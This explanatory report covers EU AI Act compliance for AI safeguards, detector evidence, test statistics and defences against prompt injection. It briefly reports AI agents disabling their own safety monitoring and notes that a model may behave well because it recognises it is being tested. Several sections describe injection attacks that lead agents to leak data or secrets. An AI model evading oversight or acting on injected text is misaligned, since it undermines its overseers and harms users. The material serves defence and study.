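For injected code, the Cyber Resilience Act is probably the more important of the two laws. Manufacturers must take due care that third-party components don't compromise a product's security, and must keep a record of the components they use. Checking packages before installation is an obvious way to meet the first duty, although the law doesn't prescribe a particular scanner. The Cyber Resilience Act's main obligations are not limited to high-risk AI. They apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for CV scorers do.

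### The most capable models

A separate part of the Act covers *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Article 55 places extra duties on providers of models with *systemic risk*, which in practice are the most capable ones. These providers must test their models, including with adversarial attacks, and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

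The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025, gives providers one way to meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to safety measures that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaking. The chapter's examples include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, cleaning the training data, and training the model to refuse. Like recital 12, the code doesn't set a required detection rate.

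Commitment 8 of the code also requires a provider to divide up four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). For an input detector, dividing the responsibilities could mean that one team sets the threshold and another checks whether the detector works.

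Signing a code of practice is voluntary. Providers may rely on an approved code to show how they meet their obligations, but according to the recitals to the Digital Omnibus, codes of practice do not create a presumption of compliance.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). On 24 August, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

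By November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and safety practices in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which three civil society organisations, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own claims about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims. The same criticism applies to most published accuracy figures for detectors.

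National authorities have also begun work on Article 5. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, completed its first inspections for prohibited practices in September (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026).

Enforcement of the two new bans has barely started. On the day they took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of undressing apps. It did so under the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. That day it also published draft guidelines on the bans, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027. Providers therefore have to comply before the Commission has settled its interpretation, although the draft shows its current thinking.

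A national authority will normally supervise the image company if it uses a general-purpose model from an unrelated developer. The AI Office will normally supervise it if the company or its corporate group developed the model, or if the service is part of a very large online platform. People can also complain to the authorities or go to court.

Fines for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower figure for small and medium-sized ones, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. An image company with a turnover of €10 million would therefore face a maximum fine of €700,000, while one with €2 billion would face up to €140 million.

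A provider may have to defend its safeguards long after it has replaced them. Draft procedural rules from October would let each of six kinds of investigative step restart the five-year period in which the AI Office can impose a fine, up to a total of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). If the rules take effect in this form, a provider would be wise to record which detector it was running, at what threshold, and how that detector compared with the alternatives available at the time.

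### China's numerical thresholds

Chinese standard-setters have taken a different approach and put numbers on acceptable performance. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, on the basic security of generative AI services, took effect on 1 November 2025. It grew out of TC260-003, a 2024 technical document that provided the following tests for a service's answers:

| Test | Minimum sample | Threshold |
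|---|---|---|
| Questions across all the listed risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last two rows resemble a minimum true positive rate and a maximum false positive rate, except that they apply to the whole service. A provider can meet them with an input filter, a well-trained model or both. The limit on wrongful refusals stops a service from passing the other tests by refusing almost everything. EU law has no equivalent figure.

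Numbers like these make it much easier for a company to know whether it has passed. If the test has 300 questions that the service should refuse, it may answer no more than 15. But under TC260-003 the provider assembles the question banks itself, within set requirements on size and coverage, so the result depends partly on how hard its questions are. A fixed set of questions is also a weak test of how well the service resists attackers who adapt their methods. And the listed risks include political content that the Chinese authorities forbid, so a high score partly reflects how well the service censors that content.

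The EU's wording avoids some of these problems because providers must take account of foreseeable attempts to get round their safeguards and keep up with the state of the art. But it leaves them less certain whether they comply. A Chinese provider can calculate whether it has met a threshold, while the image company has to judge whether a regulator or court would consider its safeguards adequate.

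## What can a detector's result show about compliance?

A provider that has to defend its safeguards will probably offer its detectors' results as evidence. Those results can show that a safeguard exists and works on certain inputs, but not that a system complies with the EU AI Act, because much of the Act concerns things that no detector measures.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
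|---|---|---|
| The operator has installed a detector | The operator has taken a recognised precaution | Whether the detector works, whether all inputs pass through it, and whether anyone acts on its flags |
| The detector scored well on a test | At that threshold, it recognises most attacks like those in the test | How well it does on other data, against adaptive attackers, or after the system changes |
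| The detector flagged an event | Someone should look at the event | Whether the event was malicious, whether it broke the law, and who is responsible |
| The detector flagged nothing | No item it checked scored above the threshold | Whether it missed attacks, whether it was running, and whether anything happened that it cannot detect |

Proof that a filter is installed does little by itself to show compliance. The image-editing company could run a filter on its website and forget to connect it to its mobile app, or set the threshold so high that the filter never flags anything. Such a filter would not meet Article 5(1a)'s requirement to reliably prevent banned images.

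Flags can help or hurt the company. If the filter blocks 40 attempts to undress strangers, the log is evidence that the filter catches some abuse. The log also shows that people were attempting this, so the company would struggle to argue later that it could not have foreseen the misuse.

A clean result on a single request is some evidence that the request is harmless. In the invented example of 10,000 daily requests, the detector passed 9,712, of which ten were malicious. A pass therefore lowered the chance that a request was malicious from 1% to about 0.1%. But nothing in the detector's log would distinguish the ten malicious requests from the harmless ones that passed.

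A month without flags is harder to interpret. Nobody may have attacked the service, the detector may have stopped running, or it may have missed every attack, as the perplexity filter in *Breaking the Assumptions* did. An operator can check that the detector is still running by regularly sending it known attacks, but this shows little about whether it would catch unfamiliar ones.

### Violations without an attack

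Input detectors and malware scanners look for signs of an attacker, but a company can break Article 5 without one. Suppose a letting agency orders a system that rates would-be tenants by their social media posts and turns away those with low ratings. If the posts have nothing to do with renting a home, this could well be banned social scoring. The staff's requests and the developers' code are ordinary, and the system does what the agency wants. Neither kind of detector would raise a flag, and this would be correct because there is no attack.

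Harm can occur even when nobody intends it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents twice weakened the company's safety monitoring after taking routine coding instructions as permission to do so.

The image service's filter can't detect consent, so if it allows a nude edit, that is no evidence that the edit was legal. If the company blocks all nudity, a flag shows that someone asked for a nude edit, but it is no evidence that consent was missing.

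### Missing controls

A compliance failure can also be the lack of something required. If a program stores customers' files without encrypting them, every line of its code may still be correct, so the program will pass its ordinary tests and a malware scanner will find nothing. Similarly, no scanner will detect that the image company has no way for people to report abuse.

*Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), a study from the compliance software company Vanta, measured how often AI-written programs leave out such controls. The researchers used SOC 2, an audit standard for companies that handle customers' data. It sets objectives, such as restricting access, but leaves each company and its auditor to decide how to meet them, so the researchers had to write their own checklists. Each of the four programming tasks had a checklist of 12 to 15 yes-or-no items.

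Three Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5) did each task twice. The first request did not mention security, and the second added one sentence saying the data were sensitive and SOC 2 applied. The table gives the share of checklist items that the programs satisfied, as a range across the three models.

| Task | No mention of security | One sentence about SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|
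| Login service | 79–86% | 86–89% |
| Database set-up | 77–88% | 100% |
| Upload page that collects personal data | 50–75% | 92–100% |
| Cloud storage tool | 47–50% | 87–100% |

The models could evidently add most of these controls but often left them out unless asked. A few controls were missing even after the extra sentence. For example, none of the login services had a way to close accounts that were no longer needed.

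The researchers also searched the programs for code that was dangerous as written. Their first list had four dangers: publicly accessible storage, weak protection of passwords, passwords or keys written into the code, and personal data in logs. An automated search of the 16 programs from the two older models raised ten alarms, all false, so the programs appeared to have none of these problems.

The researchers suspected the list was too short, so they added five more types of danger and searched the same files again. This time they found three serious vulnerabilities. One could let an outsider run commands on the server. Another let anyone download other people's documents, and the third combined the same flaw with a page that listed every user's name and email address. The study's introduction mentions three vulnerable programs, but two of the three defects it lists are in the same program.

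The researchers conclude that a clean result means only "none of the acts we enumerated". They had read the programs before they extended the list, so the study doesn't show how much a longer list would usually find. The longer list may be incomplete too.

The automated search was unreliable even for problems it was meant to find, because it only matched patterns in the text. It passed a database set-up that, outside the live service, would delete the data without a final backup. The code set this option through a condition instead of stating it directly, so there was no phrase to match. The search also flagged a rule that rejected open network access as if the rule allowed it. Its results differed from those of a language model that assessed the meaning of the code on 27 of 216 items, and the search's result was the harsher one on 21 of them. The researchers deliberately built a simple tool,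 so commercial scanners may do better.

The study is small. Each model wrote one program per task and request, all the models came from one company, and nobody ran the code. Vanta also has a commercial interest in finding that AI-written code needs compliance checks. Some of the gaps were harmless in practice, since Amazon's cloud service now encrypts new storage by default. Giving credit for defaults like this raised the lowest score from 47% to 60%. But the published files do contain the three vulnerabilities that the first checklist missed, and a larger sample would not change that.

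### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose the image company sends its service 3,000 forbidden requests and none of them produces a forbidden image. If each request has the same probability *p* of getting through, independently of the others, the chance of a clean run is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.0998\%$$

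So the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For *n* trials with no failures, this upper limit is roughly $3/n$, which gives 1% for 300 trials and 0.01% for 30,000. If users sent 10,000 such requests a day, a failure rate just under 0.1% would still let almost ten through each day.

The calculation assumes independent trials. If the 3,000 requests were 30 attacks with 100 minor rewordings each, the test might provide little more evidence than 30 trials, and the limit for 30 clean trials is about 10%.

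It also assumes that the company fixed its detector and threshold before the test. If the company tries hundreds of settings and reports the one with no failures, that setting may have passed by luck. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classification, corrects for this. With a single setting fixed in advance, 59 error-free trials are enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. Correcting for 315 tests, as the paper does, raises the number to 171. With the same correction, 3,000 error-free trials would support a limit of about 0.29% instead of 0.1%.

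Even a well-run test supports a limit on the failure rate only for inputs like those in the test. *ShiftGuard*'s guarantees, for example, do not hold if the data change in arbitrary ways. For a safeguard, the most important change is that an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose that ten in every million possible wordings of a forbidden request work. A random sample of 3,000 wordings would have a 97% chance of containing none of them. But an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly or publish it, and the failure rate on requests that use it could be close to 100%.

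In this example, a perfectly safe service would pass the test every time and the flawed one would pass it 97% of the time, so a pass is very weak evidence that the service is safe. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) has a theorem that if a test has a limited number of roughly independent trials and the harm rate is below some threshold, finding no harm can't be informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are. The harm rate depends on what the testers count as harm. If they also count borderline answers, failures become more common and a clean result may become informative.

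The same paper considers a model that behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. All 3,000 results then depend on one decision by the model, so they contain much less information than 3,000 independent results.

Persistence also helps attackers. If a detector fails 0.1% of the time, someone who makes 800 independent tries has a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. Nasr and colleagues allowed their automated attack 800 tries.

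Testing with determined attackers gives better evidence of how a detector performs against them, but the formula does not apply. Anthropic's red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on Constitutional Classifiers++ without finding a universal jailbreak. Dividing 3 by 198,000 would suggest a failure rate below about 0.0015%, but that number would be meaningless because people build on their earlier attempts. The 1,736 hours the red-teamers spent are more informative because they give some idea of how much effort an attack would take.

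### Software that assesses compliance

Some software tries to assess compliance directly, and there is a good case for it. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that AI systems change so often that a manual assessment may be out of date as soon as it is complete. They also cite an estimate that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's cost.

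The simplest tools are online checkers. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of them. Eight were questionnaires, two were chatbots and two analysed technical material such as model documentation. Ten covered the prohibitions in Article 5, but only four covered Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Only the two chatbots covered both. Asking whether a system reads employees' emotions is much easier than establishing whether it withstands attacks, which requires test results and records.

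None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether the user's answers were complete and consistent, so a company could get a reassuring report by leaving out a fact, by mistake or on purpose. One questionnaire treated all real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban concerns police use in public places, so some lawful users had to answer inaccurately to continue. One chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but correctly classified the same system as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5.

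Tao and colleagues warn that these checkers could create a "false sense of compliance", but consider them useful for a first orientation. This helps a small company that may not know which rules to ask a lawyer about. However, none of the study's six test scenarios involved the new image bans, so a checker that covers Article 5 may not handle them.

Language models can also assess a system's technical documentation. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), ten models rated how well excerpts from such documents complied with the Act. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the human experts' median rating on 113 of 120 items. Some models rated compliance higher than the experts did, which is more dangerous than rating it lower because the provider may then leave a real problem unfixed. Even an excellent rating doesn't show that the documents are accurate. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*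 (2026), a dataset for testing this kind of software, comes with a warning that such software should not replace legal advice.

Other tools test the system itself. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) turned the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into 43 automatic checks, which run before each release and while the system operates. Each check returns a pass or a fail and records the relevant article of the Act.

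The checks were tried on two business systems, a high-risk advice chatbot and a generator of marketing text. The chatbot drew its answers from a collection of documents that its operators rebuilt every week. Over six weeks, three rebuilds raised its rate of made-up answers from 3.2% to 7.1%. Nobody reassessed the chatbot, because the model itself had not changed. One of the 43 checks detects changes to the collection by comparing its current hash with the hash from the last assessment. If they differ, the check fails until someone reassesses the system.

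Some of the Act's requirements are too vague to check automatically. Article 15 asks for an "appropriate" level of robustness, for example, but gives no number. Paul and Nandy have the provider declare one:

$$\tau = \max(\tau_{\text{floor}},\ \tau_{\text{baseline}} - \delta)$$

Here $\tau$ is the share of test attacks that the system must withstand. The baseline is the share the provider claims in its documentation, $\delta$ is the largest drop the provider will tolerate, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or standard. If the provider claims 95%, tolerates a drop of three points and uses a floor of 90%, the system must withstand 92% of the attacks. An assessor can see all these numbers and dispute them. But a provider that claims a low share and tolerates a large drop only has to meet the floor, and the official European standards that might set a floor are not finished.

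The 43 checks found all eight problems that a manual audit had found in the chatbot, and all four in the text generator. The chatbot checks took 18 hours of work instead of 72, and people spent 14 of those hours reviewing failed checks. One of the eight problems was that staff reviewed only 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers. Even if those 50 were a random sample and all were fine, up to 5.8% of answers, or about 700 a day, could still be bad.

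These results make a good case for automating routine checks, but they come from only two systems, and the comparison can't reveal a problem that both methods missed. The checks also assume that someone has already classified the system correctly. They don't cover Article 5, so the letting agency could pass all 43 with a system that the law bans. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that a pass certifies only the criteria that someone has encoded.

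Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, divided the duties for high-risk systems into 11 requirements and 48 sub-requirements, and listed 66 ways to verify them. They distinguish *tests*, which measure how a system behaves, from *controls*, safeguards such as record-keeping, clear responsibilities and a manual override. Only 13 of the 66 are tests. For robustness to attacks they list just one activity, red-teaming, so even a perfect detection score would be a small part of the evidence. They conclude that no single check or number can establish conformity, which comes from combining controls and tests.

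In their case study, the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is developing an AI system that looks for cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. They preliminarily assess this detector as itself high-risk. Tests with simulated attacks are only one entry in a long list of evidence, which also covers who may authorise changes, how engineers can override the system, and what happens when its confidence drops. The list helps Scania organise this evidence, but people still have to judge whether it is sufficient.

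Marino and Lane want to automate that judgement too. They propose two programs: an "Inspector" that repeatedly assesses a system's compliance, and a "Mechanic" that repairs the faults the Inspector finds. The Inspector would need information on every legally relevant aspect of the system, including its intended use, training data, human oversight and accuracy. If any of this information is missing, the Inspector may classify a non-compliant system as compliant. An input filter, by contrast, often has only the text of a request.

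The information must also be up to date and trustworthy. Suppliers may refuse to share confidential data, and Marino and Lane describe verifying claims about such data from outside as an open problem. They also accept that their approach would be less useful if compliance has real grey areas, because the Inspector must give a definite verdict. Their paper is a blueprint, and they note that existing tools check only parts of a system, such as its documents or its models.

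Even a provider that wants to supply all the facts may not have them. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo on systems like the CV scorer. A company that builds a CV scorer on another developer's model is responsible for the finished system's compliance, but may be unable to get the technical information it needs about the model to prove that the system complies. Punzi and colleagues add that meeting the technical requirements is only a "first level of conformity", because compliance also depends on the organisation's procedures. Such a provider could pass every available automatic check and still be unable to complete its technical documentation.

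## Which controls have to cover what detectors miss?

Some controls work even when nobody recognises the attack. Operators can limit what an agent can do, keep untrusted text away from the model that plans its actions, and apply fixed checks in ordinary program code. They can also verify where components came from and ask people to approve important actions. All of these take effort or make the agent less useful, and each leaves gaps.

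### What the models themselves let through

Attacks that detectors miss matter because models sometimes follow injected instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user.

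Attacks succeeded against every model, with rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of 37 scenarios. Participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks that get only one turn.

Newer models can resist attacks much better. In July 2026 an outside company tested 72 scenarios for Anthropic, ten times each. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, without extra safeguards, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, compared with 19% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But the attackers had developed these attacks against an older Anthropic model and did not adapt them to the new ones.

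### Adding another detector

Suppose an operator uses two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks. Of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the first detector. If the second catches 90% of those, 10 get past both, for a joint miss rate of 1%.

This works only if the detectors' errors are independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$:

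$$\text{joint miss rate} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the detectors' misses. With two miss rates of 10%, the formula gives $0.01 + 0.09\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0, about 10 of the 1,000 attacks get past both detectors. If $\rho$ is 0.43, about 49 do.

A correlation of 0.43 between two detectors' misses is realistic. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested language models and a set of fixed rules on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. Two of the models each missed 10.5% of the actions. 5.2% of the actions got past both models, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. Some actions may be hard for any model to judge, but Yang could not determine how much of the overlap this explains.

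The rules and one of the models missed the same 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. A second detector of a different kind may therefore be worth more than another of the same kind. However, nobody was adapting attacks to these detectors, and the rules alone missed 53% of harmful actions in a collection they had not been written for.

Both detectors also have to examine the same attack. If the image service has an input filter and a code scanner that each miss 10%, the scanner doesn't help against injections that make the agent send out photos without writing any code, so the joint miss rate for those attacks is 10%.

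Multiplying rates from separate tests is an unsafe way to predict how detectors will perform together if the attacker used different inputs in each test. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards separately and then all together. Wherever the results were clear enough to compare, more attacks got past the full set than the separate tests predicted. The full set also refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with a predicted 60%. Operators need to test their detectors in the combination they will use.

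### Permission limits and isolation

The image service's coding agent has to read the company's source code, but it doesn't need customers' photos. If its account can't open the photos, hidden instructions can't make the agent send them to anyone, even if a detector misses the instructions.

Isolation limits a whole program in a similar way. The company can run a newly downloaded skill in a sandbox without internet access, both during testing and whenever an agent uses it. Malware that the scanner missed can still run there, but it has little to steal and no easy way to send data out.

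These limits take work and can get in the way. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), enforcing limits at each tool call lowered an agent's score on a test of useful work by 8.6 percentage points, and someone had to set up the limits for each type of task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolation as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Users often won't put up with the interruptions, and a quarter of interactive sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, start with permission checks turned off.

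An agent can also do harm with access it needs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an isolated agent that is allowed to send email. An injected instruction can make it send data out in an ordinary-looking message. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permitted workspace but did more than anyone had asked.

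### Separating untrusted text from the plan

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, prevents untrusted text from choosing an agent's actions. It uses two language models and an *interpreter*, an ordinary program that carries out a plan. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The *privileged* model reads the user's request, but no untrusted content, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
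2. The interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs information from untrusted text, the *quarantined* model reads the text and returns an answer. This model has no access to tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against fixed policies and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose a developer asks the coding agent to summarise a web page about a bug and email the summary to a colleague. The plan is to fetch the page, have the quarantined model summarise it, and send the result. If the page contains an instruction to send customers' photos to a stranger, the privileged model never reads that instruction, and no step in the plan opens the photos. The quarantined model might follow it, but it can only return a bad summary.

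A bad value can still be dangerous. If the plan took the colleague's address from the page, an attacker could substitute another address, so CaMeL also checks labels. Even those checks might not protect a CV scorer. A hidden instruction couldn't make the system delete files, but it could make the quarantined model return the high score the applicant wants.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL on groups of agents that delegate work to each other. Protecting each agent separately reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Every time an attack still succeeded, one agent had copied untrusted text into its request to another agent, which then treated the text as a trusted instruction. Passing such text through a separate channel reduced the rate to zero. Two older models accounted for most of the original 12.9%, and GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks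 without CaMeL, so the average overstates the benefit for the newest models.

CaMeL's main drawback is that the agent must commit to a plan before it reads anything. It can't work through an online to-do list, the kind of request that set off MELON's false alarms, because the privileged model never receives the list's contents. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) reports the same completion rate, and in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policy checks turned on.

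All three papers promote rival systems. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, found a smaller loss for the strongest models, but they ran CaMeL without policy checks. CaMeL also costs more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used about 2.8 times as many input tokens as an unprotected agent.

The design is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they normally look at the screen before each action. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the privileged model plan for many possible screens in advance. Their system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, and misleading screen content could still steer it towards a harmful branch of its own plan.

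### Fixed checks in program code

Operators can also use ordinary code to check a model's output. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues put three secrets, including an access token, into a chatbot's standing instructions. An automated attacker then tried to extract them, adjusting its attempts based on the chatbot's answers.

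Deep and colleagues tested nine configurations, one with no defence. Only two never leaked, and both included an output filter, a program that blocks any answer containing text from the standing instructions. They report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000. An input filter that combined text patterns with a language model failed after 39 rounds of ten attacks each. The four defences that relied on extra wording in the prompt lasted between 49 and 277 rounds.

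The perfect score is limited evidence of protection because the test counted a leak only when exact text appeared in the answer, and the filter blocks exact text. A reworded or encoded secret would have escaped both the filter and the test, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing. The results also give some support to layered defences. With everything except the output filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but their scores were too low for any to have revealed a complete secret.

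A leaked secret is much easier to check for than most harms, because the operator knows the exact string in advance and a harmless answer is unlikely to contain it. Backdoors and abusive photo edits have no such string. A programmer could write a backdoor in countless ways, and whether a photo edit is abusive may depend on consent. Fixed checks can also enforce other exact rules, such as a spending limit or a list of permitted email recipients. An even safer way to protect a secret key is to keep it in separate software, so that the model never has it.

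### Signed and traceable components

Scanners often disagree about whether a component is malicious, but software can reliably check whether it is the version its publisher signed. The publisher uses a private key to compute a *digital signature* from the file. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the file has changed. This protects the image company if someone replaces a package on a download site.

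The company should also record which version of each component each system uses. If someone later discovers a package is malicious, the company can then find and repair every affected system, though this does not undo harm already done.

A signature is no evidence that code is harmless. A malicious publisher can sign malware, and anyone who steals an honest publisher's private key can sign it in that publisher's name. A correctly signed model can still have a backdoor in its weights. Requiring signatures also rules out useful components that their publishers don't sign.

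### Human approval

People can catch problems that automated checks miss, but only if they have enough information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A prompt injection leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename looks normal, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

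Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge requests like this, with 20 people using each of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
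| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information helped considerably, but reviewers took about twice as long and still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance.

Frequent permission prompts make people less careful. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of them. It also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

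Anthropic's automated check, which the company was introducing to replace most of these prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands. That is far better, but the check is itself a detector. The testers would have added little to it, since they rejected only six of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed.

Asking users about fewer, larger decisions may work better. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they review, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

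### The legal case for technical limits

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that, to meet its legal duties, a company must have both a policy for reviewing an agent's decisions and technical restrictions on the agent's scope. These restrictions must prevent the agent from making decisions beyond what the company expects.

They reason that an agent chooses its own means to a goal, so the company cannot foresee everything it might do. A review after the event may come too late to prevent harm. The reviewer may also be unable to find out why the agent acted, because its explanation can be plausible but false. Yet the company can remain responsible. The Dutch data protection authority rejected the tax authority's defence that no human had personally decided to discriminate against benefit applicants. The company can at least control what the agent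 is able to access and do.

The argument is strongest in data protection law, which requires companies to build privacy into a system's design. If the image company gives its coding agent needless access to customers' photos, it will struggle to defend that choice by citing a weekly review of the agent's logs. Reed and colleagues, whose project Microsoft funds, apply the same reasoning to agents in general, but their extension is an academic argument, not a settled rule.

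Review is still necessary when technical limits are in place, because an agent can misuse the access it needs. The EU AI Act's new image bans also require providers to correct misuse, and a permission setting cannot fulfil that duty.
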